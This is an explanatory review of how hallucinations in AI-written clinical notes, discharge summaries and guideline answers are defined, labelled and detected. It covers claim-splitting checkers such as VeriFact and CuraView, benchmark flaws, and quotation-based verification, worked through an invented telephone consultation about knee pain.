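# Detecting unsupported statements in AI-written clinical text: automated checks, reviewer disagreement and repeated test runs

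## What makes a clinical statement unsupported

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft a good deal of medical text for clinicians, including consultation notes, discharge summaries and answers to questions about treatment. The drafts read fluently, but some contain statements with no basis in what the patient said or what the record holds, such as an allergy nobody mentioned or an examination nobody performed. Researchers often call such statements hallucinations, though their definitions vary. To judge whether a statement is unsupported, reviewers need to know what material the text may draw on. This material, called the source, depends on the kind of text.

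For a consultation note, the source is the conversation. Ambient scribes record a clinician and patient talking, and a language model turns the recording or its transcript into a structured note. A scribe in daily use may also have information from outside the conversation. It has the date of the appointment, so it can fairly turn "yesterday" into a calendar date, and it may receive the patient's name and age from the record. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that three commercial scribes, run without any patient record, filled in such details anyway. When one patient's name was inaudible on the recording, the note used the brand name of a chemotherapy drug instead.

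A discharge summary is based on the patient's record, which includes nursing and medical notes, test results and prescriptions. An answer to a clinical question may be based on a named set of guidelines. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, describes a tool that answers questions this way, SmartGuideline, in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*. SmartGuideline draws its answers from National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publications, cites the documents, and gives no answer when it finds nothing relevant.

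A model writes by repeatedly calculating which word or fragment is likely to come next, given the transcript and the words already on the page, and adding one. The basic process doesn't look up a source for each sentence, so the model can write a sentence that has none. Notes about painful knees very often contain an examination line and an allergy line, so those lines are likely continuations even when the conversation didn't supply their content. Training can make this worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to score well also tune it to guess. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their argument concerns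 factual questions in general, but a model could make the same sort of guess when a note template has an empty allergy field.

### One telephone call, four statements

Take an invented example. A patient telephones a general practitioner about a knee that has been sore since last week. The patient took one 400 mg ibuprofen tablet yesterday and thinks there is perhaps some swelling. Neither of them mentions allergies. A scribe then produces this note:

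"Knee pain for one week. On examination, mild swelling. Takes ibuprofen 400 mg three times daily. No known drug allergies."

A statement is supported if the source states it or entails it, meaning that it must be true if the source is. It is contradicted if the source rules it out, and not addressed if the source neither supports it nor rules it out. Statements that are contradicted or not addressed are unsupported.

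| Statement in the note | What the call contained | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Knee pain for one week | A sore knee since last week | Supported |
| On examination, mild swelling | "Perhaps some swelling", by the patient's own account; no examination is possible by telephone | Contradicted |
| Takes ibuprofen 400 mg three times daily | One 400 mg tablet yesterday | Contradicted |
| No known drug allergies | Nothing about allergies | Not addressed |

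The first statement is a paraphrase. In ordinary clinical use, "one week" means the same as "since last week", though strictly the latter could mean five days or ten.

The examination is a fabrication, which is an unsupported statement whose content the model invented. Its label depends slightly on what information the checker has. Someone who reads only the transcript, without knowing that the consultation took place by telephone, will find no mention of an examination and may well choose "not addressed". The statement is unsupported under either label. Real AI scribes make this error. In one telephone consultation in the audit by Fox and colleagues, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note included a physical-examination section describing the rash.

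The ibuprofen line combines the drug and strength the patient reported with an invented frequency of three a day, which is incompatible with the one tablet taken yesterday. Small alterations like this are easy to miss because the result looks like an ordinary prescription. In one audited consultation, the clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the dose.

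Published checking schemes make similar distinctions but name them differently. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks hospital summaries against the patient's record, uses the labels Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed. Not Supported covers statements that the record contradicts or only partly supports. In one of the paper's examples, a model-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. This was labelled Not Supported because, according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. The same summary had the patient arriving with vomiting, which was labelled Not Addressed because it did not appear in the retrieved parts of the record.

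Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, give each sentence of a discharge summary one of four evidence grades. A sentence that conflicts with the record gets the worst grade, "contradiction". One that doesn't conflict but has too little support gets "no support". The rest are graded strong if the record backs them explicitly and weak if it backs them only indirectly. They also point out that invented events need separate treatment, because the record is unlikely to contain a line denying, for example, an appendectomy that never happened. A checker then has no contradiction to find and can only detect that support is missing.

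Papers differ in which unsupported statements they call hallucinations. Ye and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement that contradicts the record, although their grades also cover statements with no support. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which studies discharge instructions, counts clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails. If the source doesn't mention allergies, "No known drug allergies" is a hallucination by the second definition but not by the first.

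### Faithfulness and truth

The allergy line may well be true, but the note was written from the call alone, and the call gave no basis for it. The line would still be unsupported if the general practitioner later checked the patient's record and found that a colleague had asked about allergies the month before and the patient had none.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates "faithfulness hallucinations", which depart from the material the model received, from "factuality hallucinations", which conflict with real-world knowledge, but notes that the categories used across the field overlap. Testers can score faithfulness and factual accuracy separately. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a trial of software that writes the concluding paragraph of radiology reports, in which "accuracy" meant factual correctness and "groundedness"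 meant that the paragraph was based on the radiologist's original findings.

An unsupported statement can be a problem even when it is true. A clinical note is also a record of what happened, so a later reader will take "No known drug allergies" to mean that somebody asked. A statement the model guessed correctly for this patient may also be wrong for the next one, and the two notes will look the same. Guideline tools raise a regulatory problem as well. Participants in the MHRA's workshop discussed answers that were factually accurate but outside the system's intended scope, a sign that the model was falling back on its general training. Nobody has approved that general knowledge as a medical device, and correct answers of this kind are particularly hard to spot.

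A statement can also be faithful to the record and still be false. VeriFact treats whatever the record contains as true, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that records contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text copied forward. A clinician may correct an error in a newer note, but the old note stays in the file, so a summary that repeats the error will pass as supported.

AI-written text adds to this problem once it enters the record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) points out that models now both read from the record and write to it, so one model's output becomes part of the next model's source. If nobody corrects the knee note, a later summary could repeat "ibuprofen 400 mg three times daily" and still be faithful to the record.

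A statement that is missing from the source is not necessarily invented. A doctor who writes a discharge summary by hand may know things from the bedside or from another hospital that never reached the file. Chung and colleagues therefore take "not addressed" to cover both hallucinations and new information that a clinician wants to add. Such outside knowledge rarely explains a missing statement when a model wrote the text from the source alone.

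### Inference and certainty

A useful clinical note contains the clinician's conclusions as well as what the patient said. An inference is a statement that is not in the source but that a clinician could reasonably conclude from it. Ye and colleagues give the example of a patient on long-term metformin whose record has no diagnosis code for diabetes. They grade a summary that calls this patient diabetic as having "weak support". The conclusion is sensible, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, so the record does not entail it.

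Published standards disagree about whether a reasonable inference counts as supported. The annotation instructions in *AgenticSum* (2026) require explicit, unambiguous support in the source document and forbid the checker to use clinical knowledge or plausible inference. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, writing for the documentation vendor Augnito, think that such rules penalize good notes. They sort statements into five tiers. Direct statements, paraphrases (including a generic drug name for a brand name) and reasonable inferences count as supported, while speculative overreach and contradiction count as hallucinated. Under this scheme, a note can say "likely peptic ulcer disease" for a patient who has burning stomach pain and takes antacids. The two lowest tiers are less clearly separated than the others. The paper's example of overreach is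 a family history of diabetes in the note of a patient who had reported no family history, which looks like a contradiction.

Vachhani and colleagues reasonably argue that a physician may never name a working diagnosis aloud and still expect to see it in the note. But if the clinician did not voice the diagnosis, the model has no evidence that the clinician reached it. The diagnosis is then the model's own inference, entered in the record under the clinician's signature. Clinicians disagree about where reasonable inference ends. Under the strict definition of entailment, an inference is still an unsupported statement, and whether it counts as an error depends on the reviewer's instructions.

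Even under the tolerant scheme, a medication, dose, frequency (such as "three times daily") or duration with no equivalent in the transcript always counts as hallucinated. So does a test or procedure that nobody mentioned, including an examination implied by the phrase "on examination".

The swelling is a different problem, because the patient did mention it. The patient said "perhaps some swelling", but the note lists "mild swelling" as a finding. This removes the hedge, adds a grade of severity, and changes the observer from the patient to the clinician. A faithful line would be "Patient reports possible swelling." A claim includes how sure the speaker was, who made the observation, and whether an event has happened or is only planned.

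Fox and colleagues found that scribes made claims more definite in this way. An electrocardiogram that reception still had to arrange appeared in the note as done that day, and a choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions. Liu and colleagues call subtle changes of this kind distortion, to distinguish them from outright fabrication. They describe a clinician who writes that local recurrence of a cancer is "unlikely", mainly to address a patient's repeated questions about it. A model may take the remark to mean that recurrence is being actively considered. They call the result a diagnostic overcall, meaning an unsupported possible diagnosis that a clinician would have left out. Every word of such a sentence may come from the record, which makes the error harder to catch than an invented operation.

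### What the text leaves out

An omission is relevant information in the source that the generated text lacks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission from a consultation note as information established during the encounter but missing from the note. If the knee note had left out the swelling altogether, every remaining statement could have been supported and the note would still have been deficient.

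The word "relevant" makes the definition difficult to apply, because a summary has to leave some things out, such as small talk. The study of discharge instructions therefore counts an omission only if the missing information is clinically salient and required for safe and effective care. Deciding whether information meets that test takes clinical judgement, whereas a reviewer can often tell whether a dose is wrong by reading the transcript.

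The MHRA's report also counts it as an omission when SmartGuideline, a guideline tool, answers that it lacks the information to respond although the guidance contains it. This error results from strict safeguards against invention. Workshop participants thought a missing answer could in some cases do as much harm as a false one, especially if the clinician doesn't know that anything is missing. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, makes the same point about a model leaving out a contraindication, a reason not to give a patient a particular treatment.

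### Major and minor errors

Some errors can harm a patient far more than others. The most widely adopted severity scale comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which doctors reviewed model-written notes sentence by sentence. An error is major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if uncorrected, and minor otherwise. The scale covers both hallucinations and omissions. The MHRA used it for SmartGuideline's answers, and a Japanese hospital study, *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, also used it. *One note in three*, by Fox and colleagues, uses three grades instead: "critical", which is close to major; "supporting", for errors that degrade the record without changing what happens next; and "peripheral", for errors with no plausible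 consequence.

All three unsupported statements in the knee note are plausibly major. A colleague who believes someone has already examined the knee may not call the patient in. Another who believes the patient takes ibuprofen three times a day may decide it has failed and prescribe something stronger. The allergy line could matter to anyone who prescribes later. If a reviewer insisted on treating "one week" as an error, it would be a minor one.

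How serious an unsupported statement is depends on the clinical situation as much as on the wording. In a chest-pain consultation that Fox and colleagues audited, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. The made-up allergy could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The same words would probably do less harm in a note about a sprained ankle.

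Asgari and colleagues tried to prevent such guesses by telling the model to write "not mentioned" when the transcript didn't cover something. They also told it to always document whether drug allergies are present. For the knee call, the only way to follow both instructions and stay faithful to the transcript is to write that nobody mentioned allergies.

A clinician or program checking a note will miss some unsupported statements and flag some supported ones. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported statements that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of supported statements that it does not flag. A false alarm is a supported statement that it flags. For example, a checker that required the patient's exact words would raise a false alarm on "Knee pain for one week" if the patient had said the same thing in different words.

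## Splitting a text into claims and checking each against the evidence

Most automated checkers of clinical text follow the same four steps. They split the text into claims, find the parts of the source relevant to each claim, judge whether those parts entail it, and combine the verdicts into a score or a list of warnings. A language model usually does the splitting and judging, although some checkers use fixed rules to reach the verdict. Splitting helps because clinical sentences often mix correct and incorrect details, and a single label for a whole note wouldn't show which detail is wrong.

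### The knee note, step by step

The knee note has four sentences, and a checker could treat each one as a claim. But "On examination, mild swelling" asserts both that somebody examined the knee and that they found swelling. Many systems therefore tell a language model to rewrite the text as atomic claims, each stating a single fact. Each claim also has to make sense by itself, so "three times daily" becomes "The patient takes ibuprofen three times daily". One reasonable split gives seven claims:

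| Claim | What the call offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has knee pain | A sore knee | Supported |
| The knee pain has lasted one week | Sore since last week | Supported |
| A clinician examined the knee | Nothing; the consultation was by telephone | Contradicted |
| The examination showed mild swelling | "Perhaps some swelling", from the patient | Contradicted |
| The ibuprofen dose is 400 mg | One 400 mg tablet | Supported |
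| The patient takes ibuprofen three times daily | One tablet, yesterday | Contradicted |
| The patient has no known drug allergies | Nothing | Not addressed |

The second step is retrieval. A telephone transcript is short enough for the checker to give the judge all of it, but a hospital record may contain hundreds of notes, so the checker has to search it. Usually an embedding model turns the claim and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. The search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the claim's, so it can match "knee pain" to "sore knee".

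The search returns the closest passages even when none of them is relevant. For the allergy claim, the closest part of the call might be the remark about ibuprofen, which neither supports nor contradicts the claim. In a long record, the search may also miss an existing allergy entry because it ranks too low. A verdict of "not addressed" therefore applies only to the passages that the judge received.

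In the third step, the judge compares the claim with those passages. Computer scientists call this task natural language inference, and the result depends on how the instructions define the labels. Liu and colleagues use the same three labels as the table and forbid the judge to use outside medical knowledge. They also count a difference in certainty as a contradiction, whether the claim presents something suspected as definite or something definite as uncertain. Under these instructions, the swelling claim fails because its certainty differs from the reference's, even if the judge overlooks that nobody examined the knee.

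The last step combines the verdicts into a score. Three of the seven claims are supported, so the note scores 43%. If each claim were a whole sentence, it would score 25%, because only the first sentence is fully supported. A percentage gives every claim equal weight, so an invented examination lowers the score by the same amount as a slightly wrong duration. *VeriFact*, the system that checks hospital summaries against the patient's record, reports its results as a percentage of this kind, and *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) points out that it has no built-in way to identify the facts that matter most for a patient's care.

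Some systems also correct the text. The one in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* splits an answer to a medical question into claims and checks each against seven newly retrieved passages. It rewrites the claims it labels false and checks them again, for at most three rounds. This method could remove the examination from the knee note without a clinician's help, but it could also wrongly change a true statement if the search returned the wrong passages.

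### When the split goes wrong

The judge checks only the claims produced by splitting, so a splitting error carries through to the verdict. Suppose a discharge summary contains the sentence "No fever, vomiting or rash since starting amoxicillin on 3 March." The word "no" applies to all three symptoms, but a bad split could produce "The patient has had vomiting". The record contradicts that claim, so the checker flags a correct sentence. A split can also drop the date and leave "The patient started amoxicillin". If the patient started on 13 March, the record still supports the shortened claim, and the checker misses the wrong date.

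Lists cause a different error, in which the model joins facts that don't belong together. Chung and colleagues found an example in a summary that listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions the tests had not shown. One extracted claim was that the heart ultrasound showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. The original sentence was reasonable, but no record could properly support this claim, because a heart ultrasound can't show whether a patient has that infection.

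Models differ greatly in how they split a text. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, had four language models split the same 2,168 notes, which came from three American hospital systems and included procedure notes, nursing notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. The researchers scored each split on two measures:

- Fact precision is the share of the extracted facts that the original note entails. It falls when the model invents or distorts facts.
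- Fact recall is the share of the note's sentences that the extracted facts, taken together, entail. It falls when the model leaves things out.

To calculate both, they built 987,266 pairs of texts and had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, label whether the first text in each pair entailed the second.

| Model | Facts per sentence, nursing notes | Facts per sentence, discharge summaries | Fact precision, procedure notes | Fact recall, procedure notes |
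|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.37 | 1.30 | 98.5% | 78.7% |
| o1-mini | 2.42 | 1.55 | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.05 | 0.98 | 95.9% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.58 | 0.60 | 84.2% | 49.4% |

On discharge summaries, o1-mini produced about 2.6 times as many facts as Llama 3 8B, the smallest model. Llama produced facts for only about a fifth of the sentences in discharge summaries and progress notes. On some long notes it got stuck in an endless loop.

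The recall figures are somewhat too low, because clinical notes contain fragments, such as stray units and numbers, that don't state a complete fact. When Munnangi and colleagues ignored the fragments and gave more weight to sentences with more facts, GPT-4o's recall on procedure notes rose to 92.4% and Llama's to 73.7%. The precision figures may be too high. Clinical experts who labelled a random sample of 1,036 pairs disagreed with about one in seven of GPT-4o's "entailed" labels, and GPT-4o was judging its own splits as well as those of the other models.

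Experts also read the splits of 20 notes directly. They judged all of GPT-4o's facts correct, compared with 45% of Llama's, but only one split in 20 captured everything in its note. Some splits of long notes contained more than 200 facts and still left out content.

The effect of a missing fact depends on which text the checker is splitting. If the split of the knee note omitted the allergy line, nobody would check that line, and the note's score would go up. Some checkers also split the source. If that split omitted the patient's remark about the 400 mg tablet, the judge would have no evidence for the dose and could flag a correct claim. All four models are now old, and newer ones probably omit less, but two checkers that split a text with different models can still give it different scores, even if their judges are equally good.

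Splitting by sentence avoids these errors, but it works badly on doctors' writing. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of the sentences in clinicians' own summaries were unsuitable for checking. Most of these were incomplete or vague, and others were instructions or questions, which are neither true nor false. When a language model rewrote the same text as atomic claims, 0.4% of the claims were unsuitable.

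### VeriFact: checking a summary against the whole record

VeriFact applies the four steps to a patient's entire record. Chung and colleagues tested it on the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary describing the stay, for 100 patients from a public database of records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they checked the clinician's original text and a version that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote from the notes. Three clinicians labelled every statement against the record, and the researchers used the majority label as the reference, with further review where all three differed.

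The same Llama model splits the summary into claims and every note in the patient's record into facts, which VeriFact stores in a searchable database. For each claim, VeriFact retrieves the most relevant facts and adds the type of note each came from, the kind of staff member who wrote it, and the time. The Llama model then acts as the judge, giving each claim one of VeriFact's three labels and a reason. For one summary with 30 claims, VeriFact labelled 27 Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed.

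The researchers varied four settings:

- **The number of facts the judge receives.** This mattered most. Moving up from five facts changed many verdicts, usually towards the clinicians' label. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most their hardware could handle.
- **The search method.** A search by meaning alone did worse than one that also matched exact words. The best systems added a reranker, a second model that reads the claim and each candidate fact together and puts the candidates in a better order.
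- **The scope of the search.** Searching the patient's whole record worked better than searching only the current admission.
- **The order and time format of the facts.** Sorting them by relevance or by date made little difference. Chung and colleagues take this to mean that the judge was insensitive to order and time. That is a possible weakness in a checker of hospital records, where a statement can be true on Monday and false by Thursday.

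In the preprint, the best version of VeriFact agreed with the reference labels on 92.7% of the sentences in model-written summaries. The figure was 93.2% in the paper that the journal *NEJM AI* published in December 2025, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, and the preprint concludes from a similar gap that VeriFact probably checks facts better than the average clinician.

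The preprint's figures suggest that VeriFact was about as good as a clinician at this task, but they don't show that it was better. The 92.7% is VeriFact's agreement with a settled answer, while the 88.5% is how often individual clinicians agreed with one another. Two clinicians who each gave the right label 94% of the time and made their mistakes independently would agree only about 89% of the time. The two figures also come from different units. The 92.7% is for sentences, where clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time, and the 88.5% is for atomic claims, where VeriFact scored 88.8%.

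VeriFact splits the record into the same units as the summary, and a sentence holds about 2.2 times as much information as an atomic claim, so the judge had much more evidence with 50 sentences than with 50 atomic claims. The higher score on sentences therefore doesn't show that sentences are the better unit.

Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors a checker catches, because most statements in the model-written summaries were supported. If 90 of 100 statements are supported, a checker that labels everything "supported" will agree with the clinicians 90% of the time but miss all 10 errors.

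VeriFact did worst on summaries that clinicians had written. Even when the researchers merged the two negative labels into one, agreement was only 79.2% for atomic claims and 78.5% for sentences. The clinicians had drawn on information that the database lacks, so many of their statements had no support there. For the same reason, Chung and colleagues expect agreement on atomic claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% if a doctor edits an AI-written draft and adds something they know that isn't in the database. A similar problem would arise with a new patient who has hardly any record.

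VeriFact was also poor at telling its two negative labels apart. It tended to choose Not Supported where clinicians chose Not Addressed, and one of the best-performing versions labelled no sentence in the model-written summaries Not Addressed. Merging the two labels raised agreement on the clinicians' summaries by 10–15%. The distinction matters because only a contradiction gives the doctor a conflicting entry to look up. VeriFact also doesn't look for omissions.

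The preprint tested only one judge. The later *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) contains verdicts from nine judge models in 54 configurations, covering 13,070 statements. It also includes the facts each judge received, so other researchers can check whether a wrong verdict came from the search or from the judge.

### Wrong passages and writing style

A checker can perform better in a test than in use if the testers give it the right evidence. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect using 646 pairs of answers to medical research questions. One answer in each pair is correct, and the other is nearly identical but has a small factual change, usually to a single word or number. In one pair, a finding about patients "with" head injuries becomes a finding about patients "without" them.

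Each detector received one answer at a time and labeled it true or fabricated. The researchers scored the labels by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. F1 combines precision, here the share of a detector's flags that are right, and recall (also called sensitivity), the share of errors that it flags. On this test, random guessing would score about 50%, and giving every answer the same label would score 33.3%.

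With no passage to consult, GPT-4o scored 60.2% and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller open model, scored 57.4%. With a correct passage, scores ranged from 68% to 91%. With a deliberately wrong passage, both models did worse than with none, and the lowest score was about 35%. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the quality of the evidence matters more than the subtlety of the error.

A score of 35% is close to what a detector gets by using one label for everything. The models had only two labels to choose from, and they may have called nearly every answer fabricated because they found no support in the irrelevant passage. A checker with a "not addressed" label might have handled the wrong passages better, but VeriFact tended not to use it, which suggests that adding the label isn't enough.

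The researchers also tested a simple safeguard that measures how many distinctive words a passage shares with the question before the system uses it, and leaves the case to a human if the overlap is low. In a mixture of half correct and half wrong passages, this raised macro F1 from 61.0% to 74.2% on the cases the system still answered. However, the wrong passages were easy to spot because they had almost no words in common with the questions. A search of one patient's record is more likely to return a passage about the right patient and drug but from the wrong week, and word overlap would not expose that error.

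Earlier tests had another flaw, which Kwok and colleagues call the authorship-style shortcut. MedHallu, a widely used set of medical questions, pairs correct answers written by people with false answers written by a model, so a detector can score well by recognising machine-written prose. In one example, a commercial tool for detecting AI writing rated the false answer 72% likely to be machine-written and the true one 3%. A simple classifier that used only surface features of the text separated true from false answers 80–88% of the time on MedHallu. On MedFabric, where a model wrote both answers, the same kind of classifier did so 31–56% of the time.

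This shortcut would not help with an AI-written clinical note, because the same model writes both the correct and incorrect sentences. A detector's score on a test with the flaw is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on such notes.

A representative detector that used evidence caught 82.4% of reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower", and 76.5% of changed numbers, but only 58.8% of reversed negations. The judge can check a wrong dose by looking for the number in the passage, but a lost "not" leaves all the medical terms in place, so the judge has to work out what the passage asserts about them. Splitting the text into claims can also lose a negation.

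Checkers probably score lower on MedFabric than they would on ordinary errors. The researchers kept only fabrications that had fooled a language model, and three people with biomedical training scored just 53.3% on a sample of 120 pairs when given only a retrieved excerpt. About 14% of the fabrications in that sample were unsupported additions with no clear factual error. The answers also come from research abstracts, which read differently from clinical notes.

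### Planted errors and natural ones

Because real errors are rare and expensive to label, researchers often plant them. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector that finds planted errors also finds natural ones. They took consultation transcripts with matching notes, then removed facts from the transcripts and left the notes unchanged. In one example, they replaced every mention of knee pain in the transcript, so "knee pain" in the note no longer had any support. A language model rewrote the transcripts and medical scribes corrected them. The resulting 570 altered transcripts form the Leave-N-out dataset, where N is the number of facts removed.

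The natural errors came from notes that four language models wrote from transcripts. Clinical scribes marked every hallucination, inference and misunderstanding in these notes. The researchers then measured how closely each detector's score correlated with the number of errors in a note, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Detector | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE, an existing detector for summaries in general | 0.45 | 0.10 |
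| AlignScore, another existing detector | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| A single instruction to a language model to count errors | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Facts from the note, checked by a model against the full transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Facts from the note, checked by a model against facts from the transcript | 0.43 | 0.36 |

FENICE was the best detector of planted errors but was nearly useless on natural ones. When BN and colleagues counted only errors in clinically important categories, such as diagnoses and treatment plans, its correlation with natural errors fell to 0.01. Planted errors are probably easier to detect because removing a fact from the transcript, such as the knee pain, leaves the note describing something that never came up in the conversation. Natural errors are often smaller, like the change from "perhaps some swelling" to "mild swelling", and a detector that compares topics will miss them.

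Splitting both texts into facts worked much better. It also worked better than checking against the full transcript, which surprised the researchers because the transcript contains all the extracted facts and more. They suggest that a list of facts gives the judge less to search through. But even a correlation of 0.36 is modest, since it means the detector's count explains only about 13% of the variation in error counts between notes. The test also measured only how many errors a detector reported, so a detector could report the right number while flagging the wrong statements.

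These results are a reason for caution about *CuraView*, the discharge-summary detector that Ye and colleagues described in May 2026, because its main test uses planted errors. CuraView differs from VeriFact mainly in how it stores the record. A language model turns the patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results and other data into a graph, in which each item is a point and lines connect related items, such as a drug and the patient who takes it. For each sentence in the summary, the system finds the 20 closest items and adds everything directly connected to them. A judge then grades how well these items support the sentence and names the type of any error. If it reports a contradiction, it must cite the conflicting entry.

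For one patient, standard software produced a graph of 240 items in seven unconnected pieces, with three separate entries for the patient. New instructions reduced this to 58 items in one connected graph, for example by grouping the parts of a blood count under a single test. Detection F1 rose from 55.3% to 79.1%.

Ye and colleagues created the test by having a language model rewrite some of the sentences in real discharge summaries so that each contained a plausible error, such as tuberculosis for pneumonia or a blood glucose of 196 for 96. They trained the judge, an open model called Qwen3-14B, on data from 200 patients and tested it on 1,103 sentences from 50 others. The trained judge found 90.9% of the sentences that contradicted the record (its recall), up from 43.0% before training. Of the sentences it flagged as contradicting the record, 76.5% did (its precision), for an F1 of 83.1%.

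Ye and colleagues compare this with an F1 of 63.9% for a method that searches the record as ordinary text, and they attribute much of the improvement to the graph. But that method used a different judge, Qwen3-Plus, without the special training, and its score covered every kind of unsupported statement. With the graph, Qwen3-Plus scored 65.8% on contradictions and statements without support combined. In this comparison, the closest available, the graph improved F1 by about two percentage points.

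The detector was much weaker on invented facts, which no entry in the record contradicts, with an F1 of 11.1%. It did little better on reversed negations, at 15.4%. These scores probably overstate the weakness, because an error seems to count as missed if the judge flagged it but named the wrong type.

The researchers also ran CuraView on real model output, using summaries that Meditron-7B, an open medical model, wrote for 25 patients. CuraView flagged 45 of the 154 sentences (29%) and labelled 38 of those 45 as invented facts, the category in which it had scored worst. No physician checked the flags, so 29% is not a measured error rate, and some flags could be false alarms. In the main test, for example, CuraView flagged a correct statement that a patient had received intravenous fluids for dehydration. The discharge instructions implied the treatment, but the procedure records had no separate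 entry for it.

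## Exact quotations, database queries and fixed rules

Some checks on a clinical text don't need a language model's judgment. A program can test whether a quoted sentence appears in a guideline, whether a drug appears in a patient's medication table, or whether a cited article exists. Such a test gives the same answer every time, and a clinician can see how the program reached it. But it covers only part of what makes a statement supported, and it often relies on a model for steps such as choosing the quotation or writing the database query.

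### Quotations a program can find

Some question-answering systems must follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation from the source. A program can then search the source for the quotation, and a clinician can compare it with the claim without opening the guideline. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on this task in *Verifiable by Construction*. A language model wrote 222 questions from particular sections of four American guidelines, which covered heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, every tested model received the same retrieved sections, with instructions to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short quotation and its section label to each claim.

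A program searched the cited section for each quotation. It ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation style, and it accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if the pieces appeared in the same order. A model judge then received only the question, the claim and its quotations, and classified the quotations as supporting all, part or none of the claim, or as contradicting it.

| Model | Quotations found in the cited section | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
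|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.2% | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a verified quotation to at least 90% of their claims. The other three were small models. GPT-4.1 mini did badly partly because it tended to put all its quotations at the end of the answer, and each quotation counted only toward the nearest claim before it.

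Some quotations were accurate but supported only part of the statement they were attached to. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting from 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The attached quotation is in the guideline and covers the drug, the dose and the purpose, but it doesn't mention when to start. In another answer, GLM-5.2 gave dose ranges for two statins and quoted a sentence that names both drugs but gives no doses, so a clinician would still have to open the guideline to check them.

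The same could happen with the knee note. A scribe could attach the patient's words "perhaps some swelling" to the line "On examination, mild swelling", and the program would find the quotation in the transcript. But the call contains nothing to quote for the allergy line, so a scribe that followed the rule would have to drop the line or attach something irrelevant.

Of the 401 claims by Opus that had a verified quotation but were not fully supported, 347 contained an unsupported detail, like the 12-week start. Most of the others made a recommendation sound stronger than it was or applied it to too many patients. Opus wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so its quotations had more to support, but it also did worse on sentences of similar length.

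The missing details were usually in the guideline sections that the model had read. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a language model search those sections for the missing evidence, and it found a real passage for 316 of the 345 Opus claims it tried. Adding these claims raises the Opus figure from 37.1% to 85.1%, so its low score seems to come mostly from quoting too little rather than from inventing advice. But the program confirmed only that the new passages exist, and no second judge checked whether they supplied the missing evidence.

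The figures also rose when the researchers asked for a passage supporting every point of the claim instead of a short passage, to 54.0% for Opus and 88.6% for GPT-5 mini. Part of the Opus gain may be due to chance, since two repeat runs with the original instructions gave about 43%.

The support figures also depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations by hand and agreed with the main judge on 91% and 89% of them. But a stricter judge, Grok 4.3, rated 64.1% of GPT-5.4's claims that had a verified quotation as fully supported, compared with 76.9% for the main judge. The test was also favourable to the models because every question had an answer in the guidelines.

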